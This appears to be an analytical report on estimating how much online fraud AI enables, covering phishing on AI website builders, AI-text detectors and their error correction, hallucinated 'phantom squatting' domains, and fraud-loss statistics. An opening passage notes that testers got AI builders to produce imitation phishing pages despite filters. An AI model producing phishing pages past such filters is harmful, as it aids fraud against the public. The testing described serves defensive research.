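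Netcraft found that some builders require only an email address to start, and that filters meant to block requests for phishing pages work inconsistently. Rubín and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the filters. Netcraft and Rubín's employer both sell protection, so they have an interest in presenting the tools as dangerous. But both produced imitation pages in their own tests, which is direct evidence that the filters can fail. These tests don't show how often criminals succeed or what they would have done without the builders.

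Whether AI adds fraud depends mostly on whether phishing sites on AI builders are new or replace sites made with other tools. Netcraft argues that free builders suit criminals better than rented phishing kits, which charge fees and leave payment records. If that is right, some of the growth on builders comes from former kit customers, and total fraud may not rise. Netcraft also reports that phishers increasingly imitate staff benefits portals and human resources software, which few people would recognise. Kits are less likely to have templates for these, so AI may be opening up new targets, but Netcraft gives no count of them.

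### Growth in legitimate AI-built sites

Legitimate use of AI builders is also growing, and a builder that gains customers will gain fraudsters even if they remain the same tiny fraction of the total. Netcraft's figures for platform A rose at least sixteenfold in nine months, but Netcraft gives neither the platform's name nor its size. Readers therefore cannot compare this rise with the platform's overall growth to judge whether it became more attractive to criminals.

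Suppose that platform A published 500,000 new sites in January 2025 and that each of the 250 reports concerned a different phishing site. Phishing sites would then be 0.05 percent of the new sites. The table shows what 4,000 reports in October would mean under three hypothetical rates of growth.

| New sites in October | Growth since January | Phishing sites | Share that are phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
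| 2 million | 4 times | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 8 million | 16 times | 4,000 | 0.05% |
| 16 million | 32 times | 4,000 | 0.025% |

The share of sites used for phishing quadruples in the first case, stays the same in the second and halves in the third. The public would face the same 4,000 phishing sites each time, so the share cannot replace the total, but it helps separate a change in criminals' behaviour from the platform's growth.

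The proportion of all phishing that uses a particular builder would show whether phishers are moving to it. If that proportion rose from 1 to 5 percent, phishers would be adopting the builder faster than other methods. The increase would still include phishers who previously bought kits or used another builder, so it would not show how much fraud exists because of AI.

The platforms have the data needed to calculate both shares, except for the amount of phishing elsewhere. A builder knows how many sites its customers publish each month, how many it removes for phishing, and how long each was online. Vercel can presumably tell which pages came from v0 and which a customer uploaded, which Cofense and Trend Micro could not tell from the address. None of the four security companies compares its count with figures like these. Hamed, in CircleID, calls for standardised reporting by hosting providers.

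Removal totals, like other takedown counts, would also depend on how many staff were looking. A builder could avoid this by checking a random sample of new sites every month with the same method. If 0.05 percent of new sites were phishing pages, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 50. ReDence, the AI scam detector, could examine all 100,000 in about two days. People would then need to check the sites it flagged, but the estimate wouldn't depend on who had complained.

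## Estimating how many scam pages are written by AI

A website builder that checked a random sample of its new sites would learn how many were phishing pages, but not how many AI-written pages criminals publish elsewhere. To count those, researchers have to combine infrastructure records, which list scam sites and the dates they appeared, with the text or code of each page, which may show how it was made.

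Checking page content can also correct a count based on hosting. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that writing assistants made up nearly 30 percent of the AI services that phishers misused. But the phishing pages it found on them were simple notices with a button to open a document and no clear signs of AI involvement. The criminals were mainly using the assistants as free hosting.

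### Netcraft's count of leftover phrases

Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale* gives an early count of scam sites with AI-written text, covering March to August 2024. Its clearest evidence came from pages where criminals had pasted a chatbot's whole answer, including remarks meant for the person who asked. One fake clothing shop mentioned the model's "last knowledge update" in a product description. A fake pharmacy's page included a comment that the outline should be a good starting point, and another description warned readers about fake pharmacies.

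Netcraft calls its examples clear-cut cases, which is fair because a person writing about a sweatshirt has no reason to mention a knowledge update. It also calls them the tip of the iceberg. That is plausible, but Netcraft does not estimate how many AI-written sites lack such leftover chatbot phrases.

By August the number of sites was 3.95 times the March level. In July alone it rose from 165 domains a day to 450. (Netcraft dates the lower figure to 1 January, evidently a slip for 1 July.) The company says no change in its detection influenced the July rise. In one passage it attributes the rise to a single operator of fake shops who used AI to reword product descriptions, but in another it attributes only 30 percent of the rise to those shops. If the 30 percent figure is right, the count would still have more than doubled without them, to about 365 a day.

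The growth figures also depend heavily on the dates chosen. Netcraft reports a 2.75-fold rise over July, but a 5.2-fold rise over the 30 days starting on 6 July. The second figure is larger than the rise for the whole period from March to August, so the count did not climb steadily. It must have been lower in early July than in March, or have fallen back during August.

Netcraft also does not say how many scam sites it examined. If it examined 1,000 a day in late July, 450 would be 45 percent, and if it examined 10,000 a day, 450 would be 4.5 percent. The count is good evidence that some criminals used AI to write scam pages in 2024, but it cannot show what share of scam pages AI wrote.

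### One figure, reported twice

A more widely repeated figure is 17,000 AI-written phishing pages aimed at cryptocurrency users. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (July 2025) gives this figure and places the pages on GitBook, a platform for publishing software documentation. Security Boulevard's *Phishing Threat Actor Leverages AI to Target Multiple Crypto Brands* had included it a year earlier, in July 2024.

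The original source, Netcraft's *Sophisticated AI-generated Gitbook lures phishing the crypto industry*, reports that one criminal group used AI to help create more than 17,000 "phishing and lure sites". A lure site offers advice about a cryptocurrency wallet and then sends the visitor to a separate phishing page that steals login details. Many of the lures had AI-written text, but some were little more than a screenshot of a company's homepage. The lures were on GitBook and Webflow, and the phishing pages were on Microsoft's Azure. The number of AI-written GitBook pages was therefore probably below 17,000.

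Later coverage omitted these details. Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* attributes the 17,000 pages to "various threat actors" instead of one. Someone tallying both years' reports would count the same pages twice and conclude that the problem had stayed at the same level.

Many of the lures did not link to a phishing page. Netcraft thinks the group was flooding the web with similar pages to hide the dangerous ones, and argues that criminals could not have done this at scale without AI. If so, these pages count toward the number that exist because of AI, which is the hardest of the three quantities to establish. But the argument is too strong, because spammers had software for rewording one article into thousands long before chatbots. Pages that don't link to a phishing page also increase the number of sites without directly adding victims.

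Hegel, Kinion and Madabushi report a larger number in *FreeDrain Unmasked*, with more than 38,000 subdomains hosting cryptocurrency lures on free services, including GitBook and Webflow. Red Sky Alliance's *FreeDrain*, a repost of their findings, describes unmistakable signs of AI writing on many of the pages but does not give a count. Both investigations were finding such lures on the same two platforms by mid-2024, so the totals probably overlap and should not be added together. Netcraft's newest figures, to March 2026, count reports about AI website builders, not AI text, so they do not extend its 2024 series.

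### How the evidence decays

A chatbot phrase left in a scam page is usually good evidence that AI wrote the text. The exceptions are mainly cases of copying. A fake shop might take its product descriptions from a real retailer whose staff had pasted in a chatbot's answer, and Netcraft found fake investment sites copying one another's AI-written text. Counting these phrases can also miss AI-written pages, because criminals can remove the phrases with a simple search, and a tool that writes directly into the page leaves no chatbot reply to paste. If criminals published 1,000 AI-written pages in one year and left a phrase in 8 percent of them, then published 3,000 the next year and left one in 2 percent, the number of pages with a phrase would fall from 80 to 60 while the number of AI-written pages tripled.

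Statistical text detectors can identify AI writing even when criminals leave no obvious sign of it. Developers train them on human and AI writing to recognize differences such as how predictable the word choice is. They become less reliable when new models write differently from those in the training data, or when criminals edit the text. Sublime Security, which sells email protection, quotes a warning that reliable detection may become "fundamentally impossible" as AI writing grows more human-like. A company can retrain its detector, but it then has to rerun it on its old pages too.

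Some published tests of text detectors are also very small. Teesside University reports 96 percent accuracy for a method of flagging AI-written phishing emails, but tested it on only 63 emails and one AI model. Among the most important clues were signs of urgency, which may separate phishing from ordinary email but are unlikely to separate AI-written scams from human ones. Researchers who compared the two in a much larger collection found no significant difference in urgency.

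The third kind of evidence is code style. Sublime Security summarises Microsoft's analysis of a phishing campaign detected on 18 August 2025. Microsoft's AI tool listed five signs that AI had written the malicious code, including long, descriptive function names ending in random characters and an unusually elaborate structure. Many developers run software that shortens names and strips out comments so that pages load faster, which would erase much of this evidence even if nobody meant to hide it.

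As honest developers adopt AI, code style also becomes weaker evidence that a criminal used it. A phisher who copies a bank's login page copies the bank's code, which AI may have helped to write. Rented kits weaken the evidence further, because one developer's use of AI would leave the same signs on every customer's pages.

### Correcting for detector errors

A detector's flagged share is not the share of pages that AI wrote, because it misses some AI-written pages and wrongly flags some human ones. Its sensitivity is the proportion of AI-written pages it flags. Its specificity is the proportion of human-written pages it correctly leaves alone. The flagged pages are a mixture:

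*flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)*

Rearranging gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

*true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a detector with 70 percent sensitivity flags 12 percent of scam pages. If its specificity is 95 percent, the true share of AI-written pages is 0.07 ÷ 0.65, or 10.8 percent. If its specificity is 90 percent, the true share is 0.02 ÷ 0.60, or 3.3 percent. The table shows where the 120 flagged pages in every 1,000 come from.

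| Specificity | AI-written pages flagged | Human-written pages flagged | True share written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 112 | 8 | 15.9% |
| 95% | 75 | 45 | 10.8% |
| 90% | 23 | 97 | 3.3% |
| 88% | 0 | 120 | 0% |

If the assumed specificity is below 88 percent, the formula gives a negative share, which usually means that the detector makes fewer mistakes on these pages than assumed.

A small change in specificity can also look like a trend in AI use. If the true share stays at 10.8 percent while specificity falls from 95 to 90 percent, the flagged share rises from 12 to 16.5 percent. To measure a specificity of about 95 percent to within one percentage point, researchers would need roughly 1,800 pages known to be human-written.

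A detector used to estimate how many scam pages are written by AI should be tested on scam pages. Mimecast, an email security company, tested its detector on 70,000 human-written emails and 17,000 synthetic ones, then used it to estimate the share of all email written by AI. That test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a fake payment page.

A login page may have only a dozen words, too few for an AI-text detector to judge statistically, and phishers often copy those words from the real company. Pages in other languages, or in English written by non-native speakers, may differ from the detector's examples of human writing. Text written for search engines on a fake shop is formulaic whether a person or an AI writes it.

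Kits create a further problem because they repeat the same text on many sites. If 500 pages in a sample of 10,000 scam pages use one human-written template, a detector that wrongly flags the template flags all 500. This adds five percentage points to the flagged share and nearly eight to the corrected share at 95 percent specificity. Researchers can reduce this error by testing each distinct text once and reporting the share of texts separately from the share of sites.

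### Comparing generated pages with real kits

AI-made pages might also be recognisable by their appearance. In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models produce pages imitating Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo, then compared 28,121 usable results with 64 real phishing kits imitating the same companies.

| Feature | AI-generated pages | Real phishing kits |
|---|---|---|
| Brand name present | 84.4% | 90.6% |
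| Brand logo recognisable | 18.2% | 42.2% |
| Working | 38.7% | 57.8% |
| In the largest group of look-alike pages | 73.0% | 20.3% |

Kits reproduce logos better because they contain the real image files. The gap in working pages is harder to interpret because the researchers tested the two groups differently. They submitted invented login details to each generated page, but for kits they checked the destination for stolen data. Three of the models also outperformed the kits.

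The generated pages were far more alike than the kits, though the comparison exaggerates the difference. Ji and colleagues grouped each model's pages for each company separately, and those pages came from variations on the same set of requests, while the kits came from many criminals. Pages from criminals using different models and requests would probably vary more. Similarity is also weak evidence of AI because kit makers copy one another's code.

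The correction shows that a missing logo would be weak evidence that a page was AI-made. A rule that treated every page without a recognisable logo as AI-made would have a sensitivity of 81.8 percent and a specificity of 42.2 percent. If it flagged 60 percent of a collection, the estimated share of AI-made pages would be about 9 percent. But the specificity is based on only 64 kits, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 31 to 54 percent, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 39 percent. Some of the kits may also be partly AI-made, since criminals were using them as late as March 2025.

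### Spam before and after ChatGPT

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago, working with the email security company Barracuda, found a better way to measure specificity. They studied unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that the researchers assumed people had written the emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so any email the detector flagged from those months was a false positive.

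Such a baseline simplifies the correction. If a detector flags 5 percent of the old emails and 12 percent of the new ones, and has a sensitivity of 70 percent, the true share is (12 − 5) ÷ (70 − 5), or 10.8 percent. If nobody knows the sensitivity, researchers can assume it is 100 percent, which gives a minimum of 7.4 percent. The Columbia team also tested its detectors on AI-written emails it had generated, and based its published estimate on the most precise of three detection methods.

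A study by Barracuda and academic co-authors found that AI had written at least 51 percent of spam by April 2025, but only about 14 percent of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to make a payment. Wei Hao, the lead author, says attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails, not to change their strategies (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The study also found what appeared to be reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda has a commercial interest in high numbers, but the academic co-authors and the low figure for payment fraud make the study more credible than most vendor estimates.

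The 51 percent is a share of messages, so one spammer who uses AI to send 10,000 reworded copies of an advertisement outweighs 100 spammers who each send ten copies of one they wrote themselves. The detector may also flag an email that a person drafted and AI corrected. The baseline is from 2022, so the number of false positives will have risen if people's writing has since come to resemble a chatbot's.

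Other estimates for email are much higher. *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), cites an industry claim that 82.6 percent of phishing emails show signs of AI use. Phishing, spam and payment fraud are different kinds of email, and "signs of AI use" could be a looser test than the Columbia team's. The review excludes web pages.

### Repeating the design on archived scam pages

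The same design could work for scam pages if someone had collected them in the same way since before November 2022. Researchers would date each site from registration and certificate records, run one detector on every distinct text, and measure its false positives on the oldest pages.

The main difficulty is collecting the pages. An email filter receives the full text of a message, but a phishing page has to be captured while it is online, and many are gone within a day. In the evaluation of *PhishLumos* (2025), a phishing-detection system, automated scanners often failed to retrieve the content of pages that analysts at Japan's computer emergency response team had verified as phishing.

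Pages missing from a scanner's archive would bias the estimate if criminals who use AI hide their sites more or less often than others. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scam pages, AI wrote 200. The scanner captures 80 percent of those, because they are on website builders that do little to hide them, and 40 percent of the rest. The archive then holds 160 AI-written pages and 320 others, so a perfect detector would label 33 percent of the archived pages as AI-written, while the true share of all scam pages is 20 percent.

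Researchers could combine public collections such as *PhreshPhish* (2025), a large set of real phishing pages, with older ones. But if the older pages came from different feeds, an AI-text detector's false-positive rate on them might not apply to the new ones. Text-heavy scams, such as fake shops and investment sites, are the best candidates because login pages have too few words. The shops and investment scams that the ReDence team confirmed would be enough for a first estimate of the share written by AI, but there is no matching baseline sample from 2022.

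Archives of phishing kits avoid the capture problem because they preserve code as well as text. Ji and colleagues drew their 64 kits from a set of 4,409 that APWG's members shared between July 2021 and March 2025, which includes about 16 months before ChatGPT's release. Those months are a usable baseline for text but a less clean one for code, because GitHub released a preview of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021. Few phishers are likely to have had access that early, and researchers could check this by comparing kits from the first months with kits from 2020.

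## Domains invented by AI or named after it

A chatbot asked for a company's login page sometimes makes up a plausible address under a domain that nobody owns. A criminal could buy that domain and set up a scam site for people who follow the chatbot's answer. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) described this risk for AI-written code, which may load files from a domain that does not exist. Unit 42 calls buying such domains phantom squatting, and in 2026 it tried to predict which ones criminals would buy.

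### How Unit 42 built its watchlist

The team chose 913 global brands in sectors such as finance, logistics and government. An AI program researched each brand's products and websites, then wrote realistic questions about them, such as a request for the billing portal of a postal service's online marketplace. It worded some questions as if a page existed, because models tend to answer as if a premise is true and fill in the details. After removing near-duplicates, the team had 685,339 prompts.

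Another program gave the prompts to two small, low-cost language models released in April and June 2025, using three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The answers contained about 2.1 million different web addresses. Security databases already listed 13,229 of them (0.6 percent) as malicious, and 809,455 (37 percent) led nowhere. Ordinary users would probably see fewer dead addresses, because Unit 42 designed the prompts to provoke mistakes.

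The team then looked for domains that somebody could buy. If a model invented admin.example-shop.com, the team checked whether example-shop.com was registered. They found about 250,000 unregistered domains, or 274 for each brand.

That total does not fit Unit 42's own breakdown, in which only 10.8 percent of the dead addresses, about 87,600, had an unregistered base domain, too few to contain 250,000 domains. The rest were supposedly invented pages or subdomains on existing sites. Unit 42 may have sorted the addresses by their form, counting an invented "admin" subdomain as a subdomain error even when the domain itself was unregistered.

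Unit 42 ranked the names by how consistently the models produced them. If a name appears even at the lowest temperature, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, many users could see it. A name that both models invent is also a more predictable target. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found similar agreement for "skills", the add-on packages that AI agents install. Models from different families invented identical names, and the 500 most common made up 57 percent of the invented recommendations in one experiment.

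Finally, Unit 42 monitored new registrations for names on its list. When someone registered one, the system checked the owner and the page, and removed the name if the owner was harmless, such as the brand itself.

### Five hits and an unknown number of misses

Unit 42 describes six malicious domains that its models had invented. Criminals registered five of them after the prediction and one long before it.

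| Organisation imitated | Prediction to registration | What Unit 42 found |
|---|---|---|
| National postal service | 51 days | A page offering a malicious Android app |
| Sports betting operator | 45 days | A copy of the site that collected logins |
| Competing betting operator | 40 days | A similar site from the same buyer |
| Regional European bank | 35 days | A domain that someone had owned before |
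| Postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | A phishing kit called Montana Empire |
| Bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months earlier | A fake login page for company staff |

Unit 42 says its warnings came 18 to 51 days ahead but does not describe an 18-day case. That case may be an undated benefits portal in its list of malicious domains.

Five hits among 250,000 names is one in 50,000. Unit 42 does not say how many other names criminals bought, how many went to harmless buyers or how many remain unsold, so nobody can calculate how often its predictions came true. It prioritized some names, which presumably had a higher hit rate, but does not say how many. The monitoring period was also short, since the earliest dated prediction is from 18 February 2026 and SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) reported the results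 on 2 July.

A low hit rate does less damage here than in a system that blocks existing sites. Blocking a domain that nobody owns inconveniences nobody, so a browser maker could block all 250,000 and lift the block when a legitimate buyer appeared. A brand could also buy its own 274 names, which would cost about $2,800 a year at the wholesale price if all of them were .com domains. But other models would invent other names, so neither defence would be complete.

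The cases do not show that criminals got the names from a chatbot. Several of the names just add a word such as "login", "business" or "app" to the brand, as phishers have always done. A criminal registered the Emirati bank's domain on 1 April 2025, 11 months before Unit 42's models produced the same name. Unit 42 treats this match as proof that models predictably invent the same names, but it is equally consistent with people and models making the same obvious guess.

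Unit 42 also argues that the models could not have learned the names from their training data, because the models came out before criminals registered the domains. That argument is weaker for the European bank, because the domain had an earlier owner and the training data could have included old web pages that mentioned it.

The criminal in the Montana Empire case used AI to build the phishing site. The phishing kit contained a project folder from an AI coding assistant, and session logs showed that the assistant had helped copy the real shop and write the server code. This is unusually direct evidence of AI-enabled fraud. Unit 42 also says that the criminal arrived at the domain name through a model's prediction, but the logs it describes concern the building of the site, not the choice of name.

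A comparison list would help settle whether the AI step adds anything. Researchers could generate 250,162 names without a language model by combining the 913 brands with 274 common words, then watch both lists for six months. The models would add little if criminals bought 40 names from each list, but if they bought 40 from the AI list and 10 from the plain one, the models would be predicting something that simple rules miss. Even that result would not show that chatbots send victims to these sites, which would take chat logs or records of where visitors came from. Unit 42 reports no victim who arrived through an AI answer.

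### EfficientIP's ten names

EfficientIP, which sells DNS security, reported a similar success without explaining its method. *Researchers Identify AliExpress Phishing Domains Before Registration* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the company flagged ten .cyou domains on 9 June 2026, 23 days before they went live on 2 July. Each name consisted of one digit and five letters. If the digit always comes first, there are about 119 million such names, so EfficientIP cannot have picked them by luck. It may have worked out the software rule that generated the names, or seen lookups for the domains before they existed.

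The ten domains only redirected visitors to a site that promoted a browser extension and imitated a shopping assistant for the online marketplace AliExpress. A security service had already tagged that site as phishing on 22 May, so the early warning covered only the redirecting domains. EfficientIP reported no victims, and there is no evidence in the case that AI was used. Mascellino also doesn't say how many flagged names were never registered.

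Both companies sell protection and chose which successes to publish. They predicted particular domain names, which is site-level warning. The number of hits would be a poor measure of AI use among scammers, because Unit 42's list would never include a criminal who has AI write every page but buys a random name, and might include one who adds "login" to a bank's name and uses a ten-year-old template. The number of hits would also rise if Unit 42 added more brands or a third model.

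### AI brands as bait

Other domains are named after AI products but don't require AI to create. In November 2026 the browser security company Island identified 186 lookalike domains imitating 27 AI brands, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The Hacker News' *186 Fake AI Domains Redirect Users to ClickFix Lures* (2026) reports that most of the names it lists are simple misspellings, and that visitors were led to fake security checks, browser-hijacking software or extensions that divert their searches.

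At least two of the domains were registered in July 2023, more than three years before the report, so the report's date is a poor guide to when the domains appeared. AI was also only one of the lures. Island traced one of the redirection scripts to 211 domains, including lookalikes of banks, insurers and a phone company.

Visitors reached the scams through parked domains, which usually show advertisements. Krebs on Security reported in December 2025 that parked pages often profile each visitor and send those not worth targeting to a harmless site such as Amazon. Scanners can therefore miss these scams, as they miss phishing pages hidden from investigators.

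Registrations of AI-themed domain names rise with major AI news. Unit 42 counted about 225 a day from November 2022, with surges when Microsoft added ChatGPT to Bing, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and when it announced custom versions of ChatGPT. The number reached about 760 a day in the week after OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in February 2024. Sora was not yet available to the public, so criminals using it cannot have caused the surge.

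Unit 42 classed 28.75 percent of the AI-themed domains as suspicious. It says this is 22 times the rate for new domains in general, which implies a general rate of about 1.3 percent. Interisle found 10 percent of new gTLD domains on blocklists, and against that baseline the AI-themed domains would be about three times as risky. The two organisations use different standards, so neither ratio is exact.

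### What the COVID-19 wave contained

Researchers studied the news-driven registrations of COVID-19 domains in much more detail. In early 2020, people registered tens of thousands of domains containing words such as "covid" and "corona", and security companies warned of a surge in fraud.

Kawaoka, Chiba and colleagues (2021), in *A First Look at COVID-19 Domain Names*, identified 166,825 COVID-19 domains registered between late December 2019 and September 2020. Of these, 77,333 (46 percent) had a working website. In a random sample of 10,000 of those sites, 21 percent were parked, 14 percent showed only the default page of newly installed software, and 23 percent were empty or returned an error. The other 42 percent had content, so about one in five of all the domains had a site with content when the researchers looked. Three people classified 1,000 of the sites with content and found that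 about 70 percent offered something related to the pandemic, such as health information, case maps or masks.

The share of domains judged malicious depended on the standard of evidence. Kawaoka and colleagues submitted their 10,000 sites to VirusTotal. Unit 42 used its own company's classifications in *Studying How Cybercriminals Prey on the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Lloyd (2021), in *Registrations Related to COVID-19*, searched four public sources on behalf of ICANN for reports of phishing or malware.

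| Study | Names examined | Malicious, strict standard | Malicious or suspect, loose standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, January–March 2020 | 116,357 domains | 1.7% | 36.3% |
| Kawaoka and colleagues, to September 2020 | 10,000 working sites | 3.6% | 63.6% |
| Lloyd, May 2020–August 2021 | 210,939 domains | 1.8% | 6.1% |

The loose figures mostly result from the rules used to classify domains. Unit 42's 36.3 percent includes "high-risk" domains, a category that covers pages with too little content to judge. A single scanner flagged 6,256 of Kawaoka's 10,000 sites, and the researchers suspect such a scanner may react to the words "covid" and "corona". Lloyd found a similar case in February 2021, when a source flagged about 220 domains that began with "myvaccine" and mostly ended in the name of a US state. All the ones Lloyd checked were parked.

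The strict figures leave out some fraud. Lloyd did not investigate shops selling masks or hand sanitiser, so a shop that took payment and sent nothing would not count as malicious.

### Forecasting from the surge

People registered 88,537 pandemic-related domains in April 2020. If Lloyd's later rates also applied to that month, between about 1,600 and 5,400 of those domains were malicious. An official who forecast phishing by treating them all as criminal would have overstated the number of malicious domains by a factor of at least 16.

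The official would also have been wrong about how long the surge would last. Lloyd counted 50,389 new domains in May 2020, 23,952 in June and 5,979 in July 2021. Many of the names were speculative one-year registrations. CSC's *Two Year Analysis* (2022) found that from April 2021 owners were dropping more vaccine-related domains than they registered. CSC, which sells brand protection, regards idle domains as a possible means of attack, but speculators would also let unsold names lapse.

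Even the malicious domains did not all represent additional crime. Lloyd notes that many of the fake login pages belonged to campaigns that had operated before the pandemic under more generic names. A criminal who replaced a name containing "secure" with one containing "covid" would have raised the count of pandemic-themed domains while running the same number of sites.

The choice of data source also affected the counts. *Data-Driven Characterization and Detection of COVID-19 Themed Malicious Websites* (2021) compared CheckPhish and DomainTools. CheckPhish recorded a peak of 18,495 malicious sites on 25 March 2020, while DomainTools recorded 3,981 on 20 March.

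Registrations did seem to give early warning of the pandemic itself. Kawaoka and colleagues found that they peaked in March, about a month before the first wave of infections did. But registrations then levelled off while infections kept rising until at least October, so they gave no warning of the later increase. Unit 42 found that registrations surged a few days after Google searches peaked, so the searches gave the same signal sooner.

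Researchers tracking AI-themed domains could use search data to remove much of the effect of publicity. If searches for a new chatbot and registrations of names like it both triple, publicity is enough to explain the rise. A change in the malicious share of registrations, measured by one fixed standard, would tell researchers more about criminals' interest in the theme, though not whether they used AI. During the pandemic, Unit 42 found that average daily registrations of coronavirus-themed domains grew 7.6-fold between February and March 2020 and malicious ones 6.7-fold, which means the malicious share fell by about 12 percent.

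## Comparing infrastructure counts with fraud losses

Researchers could tell that COVID-19 domain registrations peaked about a month before infections because health authorities were counting infections at the time. Nobody counts fraud as quickly or as completely. The nearest equivalent is the money that victims report losing, so researchers have to compare domain counts with those reports to find out whether scam domains increase before fraud does.

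### Reported losses beside phishing counts

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a wider database of fraud reports called Consumer Sentinel. The table draws on the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the testimony to Congress in the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) and, for older victims, Rijo's *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (2026). The FTC's 2020 figure is calculated from its statement that losses have since risen nearly 430 percent.

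| Year | Reported to the FBI | Reported to the FTC | FTC, victims aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | About $3 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | More than $6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | Nearly $9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | More than $10 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $12.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
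| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $15.9 billion | $3.0 billion |

The FBI and FTC columns rise together partly because the FBI passes complaints to Consumer Sentinel, so they are not independent measurements. Both show losses growing by about a quarter in 2025. Phishing counts for roughly the same period show very different trends.

| Measure | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | 2024 and 2025 | +26% |
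| Interisle's phishing attacks | Years to April 2025 and April 2026 | +117% |
| APWG's phishing attacks | 2024 and 2025 | +3% |
| Zscaler's phishing hits | 2024 and 2025 | About −20% |

Someone looking for a leading indicator could find a series that rose much faster than losses, one that barely moved or one that fell.

Reported losses also fell in Australia, by 13.1 percent between 2022 and 2023, according to *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony to Congress from the audit agency GAO. The Australian government credits its National Anti-Scam Centre, although the centre opened only halfway through 2023. Losses reported to the FBI rose 21 percent over the same period. Criminals can aim the same phishing domains at either country, so a worldwide domain count cannot explain why one total fell and the other rose.

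Phishing counts may also be the wrong measure to compare with total losses. Phishing was the most common complaint to the FBI in 2025, with 191,561 cases, or 19 percent of the total, but it accounted for only 1 percent of reported losses. The average phishing complaint involved about $1,100 and the average investment fraud complaint about $118,500, so one new investment victim adds as much to losses as 105 phishing victims. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a phishing email that led to a fraudulent company payment probably appears under business email compromise. Phishing's real share of losses is therefore probably larger than 1 percent, by an unknown amount.

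Phishing losses alone would be a closer match for counts of phishing sites, but the FBI's phishing category is unstable. The FBI recorded 2,856 phishing complaints from people over 60 in 2023, 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025, while APWG's count of attacks did not grow. The toll-road texts explain part of the eightfold rise from 2023 to 2024, but a change in how people describe these crimes or how the FBI sorts them probably contributed too.

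### Losses that victims report late or never

The FTC's testimony cites research by K. B. Anderson, who found that 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. If that share rose to 6 percent, complaints would rise by 25 percent with no additional fraud. Reported losses rose by about the same percentage in 2025.

Estimates of the true cost vary enormously.

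| Source | Victims and year | Estimated losses | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | All ages, 2024 | Up to $195.9 billion | Adjusts reports for under-reporting |
| FTC, in Rijo | Aged 60 and over, 2025 | $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion | The same, under different assumptions |
| Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) | Adults, 2025 | $68 billion | Survey in which 6 percent reported being scammed |
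| Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) | All ages, 2025 | $148.2 billion | Multiplies the FBI's total by 7.1 |

The FTC's highest estimate of fraud losses among older people is nine times its lowest. The FTC says under-reporting is poorly understood, particularly for high losses (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*). This matters because a small number of very large losses makes up most of the reported money. If people who lose their savings report as rarely as everyone else, the FTC should multiply their reported losses by about 20, but if nearly all of them report, it should hardly adjust those losses.

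The rate of under-reporting probably changes over time, whereas a constant rate would do little harm to a forecast. The winter issue of the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that the database gained 70 data sources in 2025, some of them in a category that includes toll authorities. The FTC counted nearly 180 sources in total in March 2026. Fraud reports rose from 2.6 million to 3 million in 2025, and some of the increase may have come from the new contributors. Adding a blocklist makes a phishing count jump in the same way.

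In 2024 the number of fraud reports was stable, but losses rose by 25 percent. The FTC found that 38 percent of people who reported a fraud had lost money, up from 27 percent a year earlier. These figures imply that the average loss among people who lost money fell by about 11 percent. Either scams succeeded more often or fewer people who lost nothing filed reports, and a count of domains would not show either change.

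Victims also report losses late. In the cryptocurrency scams that the FBI describes, victims see fake profits on a fake trading site and often discover the fraud only when they try to withdraw their money. In the hypothetical example below, thefts and scam domains both double in the third quarter. Victims report 40 percent of each quarter's losses immediately and the rest in the following quarter.

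| Quarter | Scam domains | Money stolen | Losses reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | 1,000 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 3 | 2,000 | $200 million | $140 million |
| 4 | 2,000 | $200 million | $200 million |

Thefts and domains rose together, but most of the increase in reported losses came a quarter later. The domain count would still help an official detect the surge before it appeared in the complaint totals, but not in time to prevent the thefts.

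### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI first labeled complaints as AI-related in its 2025 figures. The label covers 22,364 complaints (2.2 percent of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3 percent). It applies to any complaint whose reported information refers to artificial intelligence, so it does not mean an investigator found evidence of AI. The FTC's testimony breaks down fraud by type, payment method and means of contact, but gives no figure for AI.

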